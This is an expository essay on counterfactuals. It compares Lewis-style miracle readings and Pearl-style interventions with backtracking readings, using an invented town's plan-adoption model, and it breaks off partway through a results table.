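# Backtracking and intervention readings of "what if people adopted this plan?"

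## The question, and a town that rejected a plan

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something that did not happen had happened. "If the town had built the bypass, the shops on the high street would have closed" is a counterfactual, and its "if" part, the building of the bypass, is the antecedent. People use counterfactuals to assign blame, to learn from failures, and to decide whether to try something others rejected. Philosophers have also based accounts of causation, knowledge and free choice on them. This wording doesn't always mean that the antecedent is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that if Jones had taken arsenic he would have exactly the symptoms he has, in order to argue that Jones did take arsenic. When people have rejected a plan, everyone knows that the antecedent is false,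 so this complication doesn't arise.

A counterfactual doesn't specify everything else we should suppose. When we say "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," we assume that the match was dry and that the room held oxygen. We can't also assume that the match stayed unlit, although that is a fact too. In 1947, the philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that it is hard to determine which facts would still hold without relying on more counterfactuals.

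When people have rejected a plan, the question "what if they had adopted it?" leaves open whether their reasons for rejecting it still hold. On the *intervention reading*, the decision changes but its causes stay as they were, so the same people, in the same situation and with the same doubts, somehow vote the other way. On the *backtracking reading*, earlier conditions change too, so people are in a rather different situation that gives them a reason to adopt the plan, and the decision changes as an ordinary result.

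Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives an example of the same problem. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted both of these opposite answers, each in its own context, but thought that people soon return to the version in which the quarrel took place. Anyone judging whether a town was wrong to reject a plan faces the same choice between keeping the town's history as it was and supposing a different history that would have led the town to adopt the plan.

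### Laws or earlier conditions

The ambiguity stems from a problem of logic. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the initial conditions together settle everything that happens. An event could have gone differently there only if something had violated the laws or the background conditions had been different (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022, *Backtracking Counterfactuals*).

*Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) illustrates the argument with someone who did not blink at a certain moment. It is natural to think that if she had blinked, the distant past would have been the same, and that the laws of nature would still have held. Surely whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. But under determinism, the distant past and the laws together entail that she did not blink. These assumptions therefore imply that if she had blinked,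 she would not have blinked, so at least one of them must be rejected.

Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* considers two claims about a choice: had you chosen differently, no law would have failed, and had you chosen differently, the universe would not have begun differently. Both seem true, because nobody's choice has any causal influence on the laws or on how the universe began, but standard theories have to deny one of them. Lewis allows the laws to be broken by a small miracle shortly before the choice. Dorr lets the past differ. Gallow keeps both the laws and the past fixed, and instead rejects the assumption about which claims follow from which. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, most philosophers have sided with Lewis.

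In Dorr's answer, the past differs only very slightly, so nearly every historical fact anyone would think to mention stays the same. He argues that the deterministic theories physicists take seriously allow this, because a world that starts out close enough to the actual one stays close to it for as long as one likes. On a view like this, Jim and Jack can still have had their quarrel, so Dorr's answer does not support the backtracking reading of a question about a plan. The dilemma shows that the supposed change has to come in somewhere, but it does not settle whether the town would have had a reason to adopt its plan. How much it matters where the change comes in depends on what else the changed thing affects.

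The dilemma remains for those who think the world is indeterministic. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that it arises for any deterministic *model* of the world, whatever physics turns out to be like. A tidy model of how a town decides is one such model, and it lacks the fine detail that lets Dorr make the change tiny.

### Causal models

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each from the values of its causes. A background variable (also called exogenous, or in economics external) is one whose value comes from outside the model. Once the background variables have their values, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

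The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example. The background variables are whether someone has connected the gas (0 or 1), the setting of the knob (0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations do the rest:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

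When the knob is at 3 and everything else is at 1, the flame is high and the meat is well done. The claim that the meat would have been rare if the flame had been low raises the same dilemma on a smaller scale, because the equations cannot produce a low flame from these background values. One option is to override the equation for the flame and leave the knob alone. (The encyclopedia's suggestion is to pour in kerosene and light it with a match.) The other is to suppose that somebody had turned the knob to 1. The gas level is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the meat is rare in both.

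A cook therefore doesn't need to choose between the readings. The knob affects the meat only through the flame, so how the flame came to be low makes no difference to the meat. In *Reconsidering Causation*, an economics paper on linear models, LeRoy (2024) calls this kind of causal relation *implementation neutral*, meaning that the effect is the same whichever external variable changed the cause.

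In many relations, the outcome of a change depends on why the change happened. LeRoy's example is a family deciding whether to send a child to an expensive private university or a cheaper public one. Family income influences both the choice of university and, directly, the child's later earnings. The question "How much more would she have earned at the private university?" therefore has one answer if the family simply chose differently, and another if it chose differently because it was richer. The same is true of a plan that needs public support to work, since support is also a reason for adopting it.

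### The town

Take an invented town, with numbers invented for illustration. Three background variables describe its situation, and each is either 0 or 1:

- *S* is 1 if the public supports the plan, which has a chance of 0.3.
- *E* is 1 if there is an emergency, which has a chance of 0.1.
- *D* is 1 if the town's leader decrees that the plan go ahead, which has a chance of 0.05.

The three are independent of one another, so that learning about one tells an observer nothing about the others. The town adopts the plan (*A* = 1) if any of them is 1, and otherwise rejects it (*A* = 0). The town's welfare is

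*Y* = −20*E* + *A*(14*S* − 4).

The first term is the harm done by an emergency, which is 20 whether or not the town has a plan. The second term is the effect of the plan. Adopting it subtracts 4 and, if the public supports it, adds 14, so the plan gains 10 with support and loses 4 without it. The plan has no effect on emergencies, and the two are linked only because an emergency frightens the town into adopting the plan.

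The background variables have eight possible settings. Multiplying the chances gives the probability of each setting, and the equations give the resulting decision and welfare.

| *S* (support) | *E* (emergency) | *D* (decree) | Chance | *A* (adopted) | *Y* (welfare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5985 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2565 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0665 | 1 | −24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0315 | 1 | −4 |
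| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0285 | 1 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0135 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0035 | 1 | −24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0015 | 1 | −10 |

The top row shows what actually happened. There was no support, emergency or decree, the town rejected the plan, and welfare was 0. Because this is the only row in which the town rejects the plan, anyone who knows the equations and hears of the rejection can work out the rest.

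The three background variables do quite different jobs. Support makes the town adopt the plan and also makes the plan work. An emergency makes the town adopt the plan and does separate damage of its own. A decree makes the town adopt the plan and does nothing else. In LeRoy's terms, the relation between adoption and welfare is about as far from implementation neutral as three variables can make it. (A real town would be messier. People who watched their leader impose a plan by decree might well support it less, and the equations leave that out.)

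With *S*, *E* and *D* all at 0, the equation for *A* gives rejection, so one must change something to suppose that the town adopted the plan. One can replace that equation with *A* = 1, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl does, or keep it and change at least one of the background values. Under the second approach, the town adopts the plan in seven rows of the table, with welfare ranging from −24 to 10, and one needs a way to decide which of those rows are the plausible alternatives to what happened.

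### Who is asking, and when

People can ask the same "what if" question to decide different things. Fallenstein's post on decision theory, *Third-person counterfactuals*, distinguishes two cases. In a first-person counterfactual, someone imagines doing X while deciding whether to do X. In a third-person counterfactual, someone imagines another agent doing X while deciding whether that agent should have done it. The town's leader asks a first-person question when weighing a decree. A council in the next valley that reads about the rejection in the newspaper asks a third-person one. Most people who ask "what if people adopted this plan?" are closer to the council than to the leader, because adoption is mostly up to others.

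Fallenstein also distinguishes between asking whether another agent would have done better and asking whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. She finds the first question easier to analyse, but suspects that people really care about the second. The question about the plan has a similar ambiguity, with the town in place of the agent, because a town in which the public supports the plan is, for many purposes, a different town.

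Tense also matters, because a conditional about the future becomes a counterfactual when its antecedent proves false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin toss. Before the toss, one says, "If it lands heads, you will win the bet." After it lands tails, one says, "If it had landed heads, you would have won." Similarly, after the town rejects the plan, "If the town adopts the plan, it will do well" becomes "If the town had adopted the plan, it would have done well."

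But unlike the coin, which has not yet been tossed, public support is already settled the day before the vote, though the asker may not know whether the public supports the plan. The history that the future-tense question leaves in place therefore includes present facts she doesn't know, and she can only give *S* a chance of 0.3. If she then supposes that the town has public support, she contradicts nothing she knows. If a reliable friend told her that the town was going to adopt the plan, she would think support more likely because she had learned something, even though no fact about the town had changed. This makes it easy to confuse "I would find out that there is support" with "there would be support where in fact there is none". The difference is clearer in the past tense, because after the vote she knows that *S* was 0, and supposing that the public supported the plan means supposing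 that the past was different.

The past tense can itself favour a backtracking reading, though. Suppose a friend who is a thrill-seeker but not suicidal is sitting on the edge of a high roof with no net below. "If your friend were to jump, they would fall to their death" sounds right. So does "If your friend had jumped, they would have made sure there was a net." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this second, backtracking thought is easier to hear with "had jumped" than with "were to jump". Gallow discusses a version in which two people on the roof disagree in this way, and he thinks neither says anything false, because one holds fixed that there is no net and the other that there is no death wish. A question about a plan that a town *had* adopted may therefore make a listener more likely to imagine a town with good reasons for adopting it, even if nobody meant to ask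 about such a town.

A past-tense question can also be about what the evidence supported at an earlier time. Suppose detectives had narrowed a murder down to Oswald or Jones and then arrested Oswald. If someone asked why they had also brought Jones in, they might answer, "If it hadn't been Oswald, it would have been Jones." They mean that their evidence had left only those two suspects, and Jones may never have intended to kill anyone. Someone who asks about the town in this sense wants the forecast from before the vote, restated in the past tense.

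The public did not support the plan, there was no emergency, the leader issued no decree, the town rejected the plan, and its welfare was 0. After the vote, someone who knows the equations and all of the facts asks a third-person question: what would the town's welfare have been if it had adopted the plan?

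## Lewis: the same past and a small miracle

When people work out how things might have gone, they freely use what they know about the past. In Dorr's example, someone might say that if John had skipped breakfast today, it would have been his first time in months. That makes sense only if John's earlier breakfasts would still have happened. What people know about the future is less safe to use, because some of it might not have come true. Lewis built his account of counterfactuals around this difference. Someone who reasons this way about the town holds the public's lack of support fixed, because it came before the vote. With *S* and *E* at 0 and *A* at 1, welfare is −4.

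People can talk each other out of this way of reasoning, though, as in the example of Jim and Jack. After giving the argument that there would have been no quarrel if Jim had asked for help, Lewis considers whether Jim loses anything by being too proud to ask. He doesn't, because Jack is so angry that asking would be useless. Anyone who agrees is again assuming that the quarrel took place, moments after accepting that it wouldn't have.

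Lewis explains this by saying that counterfactuals are vague and that people resolve the vagueness differently in different contexts. He thinks we can rightly say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. On what Lewis calls the *standard resolution*, the past stays as it was and the old causes somehow fail to have their usual effects, so Jim would have overcome his pride. On a special resolution, the past would have been different. If a speaker offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to the special resolution to give the speaker a chance of being right, and they switch back when the need has passed. English speakers often signal the switch with a clumsier construction, as in "there would *have to have been* no quarrel".

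On this view, it is not a mistake to say that the town would never have adopted the plan unless people had supported it. As long as the conversation keeps to that reading, the right figure for welfare is 10. However, Lewis draws the distinction only to ask his readers to ignore backtracking. He wanted to explain why the future depends on the present but the past doesn't, and he treated the standard resolution as the thing to be explained, without arguing that it is the better way to judge a decision.

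### The run-up to the decision

Lewis begins with a method for evaluating a supposition about a particular time. History stays exactly as it was until shortly before that time. Then, during a short *transition period*, events differ just enough to make the antecedent true. After that, events follow the actual laws of nature.

The transition period prevents absurd jumps. Suppose a match lay still, a foot from the striking surface, until noon. If someone had struck it at noon and the past had been exactly the same until then, the match would have crossed that foot instantly. Lewis would rather let the past differ slightly just before noon. He also hopes that the transition could go in several ways, so that there is no definite, detailed answer to how the last moments before the antecedent would have differed. If there were, it would be hard to explain why the later event had not caused the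 earlier ones.

A longer run-up is sometimes necessary. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, imagine people in New York in July who say that if they were at Wimbledon right now, they would be enjoying the tennis. If the past had to stay the same until a second ago, they would have crossed the Atlantic in a second and would be bewildered or dead. Their claim sounds sensible because listeners allow time for an ordinary journey, though Holguín and Teitel think it is largely indeterminate how much time. This could matter a great deal for a question about a popular vote, because a run-up long enough to contain a campaign is also long enough for the public to change its mind.

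Lewis thought the recipe worked well in ordinary cases, but it doesn't cover "If kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about any particular time. It also rules out time travel and backward causation by definition, and he thought people could make sense of stories about both. So he looked for a general theory that would give the same results as the recipe in ordinary cases.

### Nixon's button

Lewis's general theory compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. Whether a counterfactual is true therefore depends on what counts as similar.

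The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong answer about President Nixon and the nuclear button. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where he pressed it and a small fault stopped the missiles is far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war, so the theory seems to make the sentence false.

Lewis replied that offhand impressions of similarity are the wrong guide. One should start from the counterfactuals that people accept and work out what kind of similarity would make them true. He arrived at four priorities, in decreasing order of importance:

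1. Avoid big, widespread, diverse violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world *perfectly* as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, localised, simple violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

To test them, Lewis supposes that the laws are deterministic, that the button works, and that nobody can stop an attack once it has begun. In fact Nixon doesn't press it. There are four main candidates for the closest world in which he does.

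| What happens | Violations of law | Perfect match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| Extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the missiles launch | One small | Until shortly before he presses |
| Nixon presses the button because earlier conditions were different | None | At no time |
| Extra neurons fire, he presses, and the signal vanishes on its way to the missiles | Two small | Until shortly before he presses |
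| Extra neurons fire, he presses, and the signal and every trace of the press vanish | One small, one big | At all times except a short interval |

Fine's sentence is true only if the world where the missiles launch comes out closest. Its main rival for obeying the laws is a world with no miracle at all. Under determinism, two worlds that obey the same laws and differ at any time differ at every time, so the miracle-free world doesn't match ours perfectly even in the remote past. The second priority, perfect match, outranks the third, avoiding small miracles, so a world with a long stretch of perfect match and one small miracle is closer than a world with neither.

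If the signal vanishes in the wire, the cities survive, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and the click is on tape. He is still trembling and has drunk more of his gin. Light carrying the image of his finger has already left through the window. The second small miracle therefore makes later history only approximately similar to ours, which counts for little or nothing under the fourth priority.

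Perfect match could return only if every one of those traces disappeared. That would take many more miracles, which together make a big one because they differ in kind: removing a current from a wire is a different sort of change from rearranging the magnetic grains on a tape. Under the first priority, avoiding a big miracle matters more than securing perfect match for the whole future.

None of the four priorities mentions the past or the future. Lewis gets the difference between them from a fact about the world, which he calls an *asymmetry of miracles*. A small miracle is enough to leave the actual course of history, but rejoining it perfectly takes a big one. He thinks this is because an event leaves very many traces, and many separate sets of them would each be enough, given the laws, to establish that it happened. By contrast, few events have more than one or two sufficient causes beforehand.

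The priorities fit the recipe less well at the transition period. Glynn, in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, discusses the philosopher James Woodward's point that a miracle at the very moment of the antecedent would preserve slightly more of the past than a miracle shortly before it. The second priority therefore seems to leave no room for a transition, unless the sudden change takes a bigger miracle.

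In Woodward's example, a driver in the left lane misses an exit on the right and is late. If she had been in the right lane, she would have been on time. But if her car had jumped lanes instantly, other drivers might have swerved into her path, and she might have missed the exit anyway. This is a good reason to want a run-up in which she changes lanes gradually, but it is unclear whether Lewis's four priorities provide one.

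### One vote and 2,001 votes

A casting vote, like Nixon's decision, is made by one person. Suppose the town's council is tied and its chair votes against the plan. A small miracle, a few extra neurons firing in her brain shortly beforehand, would be enough for her to vote in favour. Everything up to that moment stays the same, including the public's lack of support, and the plan goes ahead with welfare at −4. In another world, the public comes round to the plan some weeks earlier and persuades her. That world also needs a miracle, or a different past all the way back, and it is further away by Lewis's second priority because it matches actual history for less time.

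Now suppose the town holds a referendum instead, and the plan loses by 7,000 votes to 3,000. For it to win, 2,001 people have to switch, making the result 5,001 to 4,999. Lewis doesn't discuss collective decisions, but his priorities apply to them. If the voters switch at the last minute with nothing earlier to explain it, a separate miracle has to occur in each of 2,001 brains across the town. Together, these look like the kind of big, widespread miracle that Lewis's first priority is to avoid.

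A single small miracle could do the same job if it came earlier. Say that on the evening before the vote, a few extra neurons fire in a campaigner's brain. She hits on the argument she had been missing and makes a speech that wins over 2,001 opponents. The next day they vote for the plan, and no further law fails. If the late switches count as a big miracle, this world is closer to the actual one, even though it departs from actual history sooner. But in this world the public supports the plan. *S* is now 1 and welfare is 10, which is the backtracking answer, although Lewis chose his priorities in order to avoid backtracking. (A bare majority of last-minute converts might not be enough support to make a real plan work, but in the model *S* is simply 0 or 1.)

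Whether this argument succeeds depends on what makes a miracle big. The miracle that would erase every trace of Nixon's act consists, in Lewis's words, of "a multitude of little miracles, spread out and diverse". The 2,001 changes of mind are a multitude and are spread out, but they aren't diverse, because each is the same sort of event, a few neurons firing in someone's brain. If a big miracle has to be diverse, the late switches are only many small ones. They then violate only the third priority, the second priority favours them because they come later, and the answer goes back to −4. The 1979 paper doesn't discuss large numbers of miracles of one kind.

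Woodward thinks that enough small miracles add up to a big one, and he uses the same argument in a general form against Lewis. As Glynn describes it, an event *b* causes many events, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and separately causes another event, *e*. If none of the *c*s had happened, *e* should still have happened, because the *c*s don't cause it. But preventing each *c* separately takes *n* small miracles, which for a large *n* add up to a big one, while preventing *b* takes only one small miracle. Lewis's priorities therefore select a world without *b*, where *e* doesn't happen either. Glynn cites a postscript that Lewis published in 1986 for the claim that many small miracles make a big one. In the town, *b* could be the public's dislike of the plan, which causes both thousands of votes against it (the *c*s) and the lack of cooperation that would make it fail (*e*).

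Even if numbers are enough, the first priority doesn't guarantee a change in public support. It only favours a world without a big miracle, and other small miracles could also make the plan win. The official who counts the votes might write the two totals in the wrong columns, so that the town adopts a plan most people voted against. A printer might swap the labels on the ballot paper, so that thousands of opponents vote for the plan by accident. In both cases the town adopts the plan, the public still dislikes it, and welfare is −4. The official's mistake also happens after the campaigner's speech and so preserves more of the past. If the antecedent is only that the town adopted the plan, the world with that mistake is therefore closer to the actual world than the one with the speech.

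The speech ranks higher only when "if people had adopted the plan" means that a majority had knowingly chosen it, which is surely what most people who ask the question mean. On that reading, the referendum argument poses a real problem for Lewis's priorities if many small miracles of one kind add up to a big one.

For Woodward's cases, where many events have to be different, Glynn proposes stipulating that each event changes through its own small miracle, however many that takes. In the referendum example, this keeps public opinion as it was and gives −4, but the four priorities no longer select the relevant world. Pearl doesn't have to add up miracles, because he replaces only the equation for the decision and leaves the others alone.

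### Elga and the cooked egg

The asymmetry of miracles is meant to explain why the past stays the same, so that nobody has to stipulate it. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that this asymmetry doesn't exist in many ordinary cases. At 8:00, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Lewis would say that a small miracle just before 8:00 could have stopped her, but that a miracle after 8:05 would have to be big to reconcile her not cracking the egg with all the evidence that she did, whereas Elga thinks a small miracle would be enough in the second case too.

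He starts from the state of the world at 8:05 and runs the laws backwards. If nothing is changed, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it. This obeys the laws, but it requires extremely precise coordination among huge numbers of molecules. Nearly all microscopic arrangements that look the same to the eye lack that coordination.

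So Elga moves a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and again runs the laws backwards. The altered molecules disturb their neighbours, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form. The egg stays in the pan, where it is cooler at earlier times and rotten at still earlier ones.

In this world, viewed in the usual direction of time, a puddle of rotten slime slowly turns into a fresh, warm, cooked egg that nobody ever cracked. A tiny miracle occurs at 8:05, and from then on everything matches the actual world perfectly. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing it, but both records are false. Lewis had assumed that producing those traces would require a miracle, but in Elga's world they arise lawfully, through molecular motions that would look coordinated. Elga expects the same for other processes that are hard to reverse, such as milk mixing into coffee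 or a glass shattering.

One world now matches ours perfectly before the event and the other matches it perfectly afterwards, each at the price of one small miracle. The second priority can separate them only by how much of space and time lies on each side, as Glynn notes. That would be an odd way to decide what would have happened to Gretta's breakfast. It would be no better for the town. If a world of the later kind were the closest one in which the town adopted its plan, then adopting it would have made no difference to anything today. (Elga's example is of something *not* happening, and it may be harder to find a small change that leads back to a proper vote in favour.)

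Glynn replies that we can give up on deriving the result and simply stipulate that the relevant worlds match the actual past until just before the event, contain a small miracle there, and obey the laws afterwards. Lewis began with roughly this recipe and saw two drawbacks in it. It isn't a general theory of counterfactuals, and it leaves no room for backward causation.

Neither drawback matters much for someone asking about a town's plan, because the question is about a particular time and involves no time travel. Elga's objection seriously weakens Lewis's explanation of why people hold the past fixed, but it gives them no reason to stop holding it fixed.

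### Dorr and the glass of water

Dorr objects to the miracles themselves. In Dorr's example, Frank is a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a law, *L*, which is simple, deterministic and in fact true. He is debating with Nancy, who wrongly believes that *L* has isolated exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. On Lewis's account, if somebody had, the past would have been the same until shortly before, when a small violation of law would have occurred. *L* would then have had an exception, so Nancy would have been right and Frank would have spent his career defending a false law.

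This would also give Frank a strange reason not to regret any foolish thing he does, since he can tell himself that if he hadn't done it, his life's work would have been wrong.

Dorr takes another case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Alice is very confident that a certain proposition is a true deterministic law. She has to affirm it or deny it, and she cares only about speaking the truth. Suppose she follows causal decision theory, which tells people to choose the act they expect would have the best results if they performed it, and that she also believes the past would be the same whatever she did.

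If the proposition would be true were she to affirm it, then the past and the law together guarantee that she affirms it. If she had denied it with the same past, the law would have failed, and her denial would have been true. So she must think it at least as likely that a denial would be true as that an affirmation would be. If she also thinks there is some chance that the proposition would be false either way, denying it is strictly better. So if she cares only about saying what is true, she ought to deny something she firmly believes. Dorr finds this absurd, and it is one of his reasons for letting the past differ instead of the laws.

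One response, from Marc Lange, David Braddon-Mitchell and Boris Kment, whom Gallow cites, is to allow an actual law to remain a law in a world where something violates it. This doesn't help Frank, who defended the *truth* of *L*. A defender of miracles might say that the laws would have held apart from small, local exceptions, but an exception is exactly what Nancy believed in.

Holguín and Teitel have a better reply, and it counts against Lewis's general principle as well as Dorr's. They argue that counterfactuals depend too much on context for it to be true in general that the laws, or the past, would have been the same. People easily find themselves in conversations where they ignore one or the other. If that is right, Frank's case shows that people hold the laws fixed when someone's beliefs about the laws are at stake, but not that they must do so when they ask how a council might have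 voted.

Dorr anticipates such a reply and doubts that the context really shifts. The claim about the glass of water sounds false even to someone who has no idea what Frank's career was about. People also combine such claims with ordinary facts about the past. They say, for example, that if Frank had been given water, it would have been the fifth debate in a row in which only the defender of the true view had a glass. These are fair points against the idea that anyone who mentions laws has moved into a special context. But they give no reason to think that one rule covers every context, and we don't need such a rule to answer the question about the town. In the case of the council chair, Lewis's account implies that a law is broken in her brain, and Dorr's implies that the past is different in ways nobody could detect. Public support stays at 0 and welfare at −4 on both accounts.

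Dorr's approach does make a difference to the referendum, because it removes the need to count miracles. He argues that any medically possible pattern of neural firing could arise within a few seconds, without breaking the laws of nature, from a past almost exactly like the actual one. He also relies on an unproved but plausible conjecture from statistical mechanics that one such fluke doesn't make the next less likely. If so, 2,001 voters could all switch at the last moment without any violation of the laws of nature or any noticeable difference in the town's history. Public opinion before the vote would be the same as it actually was, and welfare would be −4.

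But Dorr doesn't think people should always choose the latest possible departure from actual history. Suppose Fred tells Mary on the phone that if he were with her now, he would give her a hug. The laws of nature allow for a freak gust of wind to have carried him to her a moment ago, but he would then have been too shaken to hug anyone. It is better to suppose that he set out earlier and travelled in the normal way. Two thousand and one simultaneous flukes in the polling booths are much like the gust of wind, and a successful campaign is like the journey. If the same preference applies to votes, a listener looking for an unremarkable way for the referendum to have gone differently will suppose that the public had changed its mind, and the answer is 10 again.

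## Pearl: setting the choice and leaving its causes alone

In the referendum, the answer depended on how the voters came to change their minds. Judea Pearl's method leaves this unspecified. It takes a causal model and replaces the equation that produces the decision with the supposed decision.

### Replacing an equation

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, introduces the operation with a two-part circuit. One part doubles its input *X* to give *Y*, and the other adds 1 to *Y* to give *Z*, so *Y* = 2*X* and *Z* = *Y* + 1. If an engineer holds *Y* at 0, the doubling part no longer controls *Y*, so *Y* = 0 replaces *Y* = 2*X*. *Z* is now 1, and *X* is unchanged.

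The engineer can't tell from algebra alone which equation to remove. A mathematician may rewrite *Y* = 2*X* as *X* = *Y*/2 without changing its meaning. As a description of a circuit, though, *X* = *Y*/2 means that *Y* controls *X*, so holding *Y* at 0 would make *X* 0 as well. Each equation in a causal model therefore has to be the equation *for* one variable, describing the mechanism that produces its value. The town's equation for *A* describes how support leads to adoption, so it can't be rearranged into an equation for support.

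Pearl writes do(*A* = 1) for replacing the equation for *A* with the constant 1. This is different from finding out that *A* is 1. If we see that the grass is wet, we think it more likely that it rained, but if we wet the grass ourselves, we have no more reason to think so than before.

The same difference leads to two forecasts before the vote. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the town will adopt the plan should raise the chance of public support from 0.3 to about 0.75, because support is the most common reason for adoption. Averaging over the seven rows in which the town adopts the plan gives an expected welfare of about 1.5. Someone who instead supposes do(*A* = 1) leaves the chance of support at 0.3 and the chance of an emergency at 0.1. Expected welfare is then −20 × 0.1 + 14 × 0.3 − 4 = −1.8. Hearing that the town was adopting the plan would therefore be good news, even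 though imposing the plan on a town picked at random would result in negative welfare on average.

### The three steps

After the vote, the asker has facts to work with. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure for combining them with a supposition that contradicts one of them:

1. *Abduction.* Use the facts to work out the background variables, or at least to update their probabilities. The town's rejection of the plan shows that *S*, *E* and *D* are all 0.
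2. *Action.* Delete the equation for the decision and write *A* = 1 instead.
3. *Prediction.* Work out welfare from the altered set of equations and the background values found in the first step: *Y* = −20 × 0 + 1 × (14 × 0 − 4) = −4.

The town's actual welfare was 0, so on this reading adopting the plan would have cost it 4.

The figure is −4 rather than −1.8 because of the abduction step. The forecast before the vote included a 30% chance that the public was in favour, but the rejection showed that it wasn't. The same step gives a very different result for towns that adopted the plan. Suppose many towns follow these equations, and we know only that one of them adopted the plan. Its expected welfare is about 1.5. If we set *A* to 0 and leave its probable circumstances alone, its expected welfare is about −5, because about a quarter of adopting towns have an emergency that would have hurt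 them anyway. The plan therefore raised adopters' welfare by about 6.5 on average. The average gain from adopting is only 0.2 across all towns, and −4 in towns that rejected the plan.

Pearl notes that statisticians call the 6.5 the *effect of treatment on the treated*. All three figures follow from the intervention reading, and none of them involves changing history. An adviser who measured the plan's benefit perfectly, but only in towns that chose it, would be badly wrong to promise the same benefit to a town that had turned it down.

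Nothing upstream of the choice can change, because the first step gives *S*, *E* and *D* their values and the later steps never revise them. Replacing the equation for *A* can affect only variables that depend on *A*, directly or through other variables, and here the only one is welfare. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that this holds in every model without causal loops. If people who disliked a plan might come to like it once it was in force, the model would need a separate variable for support after the vote, and that variable could change.

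Pearl forbids reasoning from the *supposed* adoption back to its causes. "They would never have adopted it unless they supported it" relies on the equation for *A*, which the second step has deleted. He does allow such reasoning from the real choice. In the abduction step, we infer a lack of support from the actual rejection.

### Acts and actions

In his textbook *Causality*, Pearl distinguishes an *act* from an *action*. An act is a choice seen from outside, as the result of a person's motives, beliefs and circumstances. Other people can predict an act and use it as evidence of the person's motives. An action is a choice seen from inside, as an option still open to the person deliberating. She can't yet treat it as evidence of her motives, because she hasn't made the choice.

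In the slides of his talk *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl labels the two views "explained reaction" and "decision". He also quotes a short verse from the textbook against using what an act would reveal about its motives to decide whether to perform it. In *Causation and Decision Theory*, Pearl (2021) gives an example of this mistake. People who visit the doctor are more likely to be seriously ill than people who don't, so a patient who reasoned this way would stay home to improve her chances of being well.

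Some philosophers go further and hold that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the agent's own acts. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that this should cover only acts the agent can perform now, not those that will become available later. In the town, a neighbour can use the 0.05 chance of a decree to forecast what will happen. On Ledwig's version, the leader should leave that probability out of her deliberation on the morning she decides whether to issue a decree.

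An adviser is usually asked about someone else's choice. To the council in the next valley, the town's rejection is an act, from which it should learn that the public opposed the plan. If the council then asks whether the voters ought to have chosen differently, it takes the voters' position, in which adoption was an option. It sets *A* to 1 and gets −4. The council uses the evidence from the actual vote but not the evidence that a vote to adopt would have given.

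The case is different if the adviser wants to know what her own advice would do. Suppose a consultant is deciding whether to publish a report in favour of the plan before the vote. Others control the vote, so she has to predict it with the equation for *A* in place. If her report would win the public over, *S* would change to 1, and the town would adopt the plan and gain 10. If it would only persuade the leader to issue a decree, *D* would be 1 and the town would end up at −4. If it would persuade nobody, the town would reject the plan and stay at 0. She could set *A* directly to find out what would follow from adoption under present conditions, but her report may not be able to bring about adoption under those conditions.

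### Which choice to set

Pearl's method gives an answer once we've said which variable to set, but it doesn't determine which variable an English sentence refers to. *Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why this matters with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box if it foresees that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player can also take a second box, which always contains a small sum. If we set the player's *action*, the prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes always pays more. If we set what the post calls her "innards", the physical make-up that produces her choices, the prediction changes too, because the predictor has scanned them. She then gets more money if she has the make-up of someone who takes one box. Both calculations are interventions in Pearl's sense, but they lead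 to opposite recommendations.

"People adopted the plan" is at least as vague. It might mean that a majority voted for it, that officials announced that it had passed, that people actually did what it asked of them, or that they were the sort of people who welcome such plans. The town's equations can separate these if we add one variable. Let *C* be 1 if people are ready to do their part in the plan. They are ready exactly when they support it, so *C* = *S*, and welfare is now

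*Y* = −20*E* + *A*(14*C* − 4).

Since *C* always equals *S* when nobody interferes, every row of the original table comes out as before. But it is now possible to set compliance without touching support. Starting from the town that rejected the plan, these are the results:

| What we set | Support (*S*) | Compliance (*C*) | Adopted (*A*) | Welfare (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vote, *A* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
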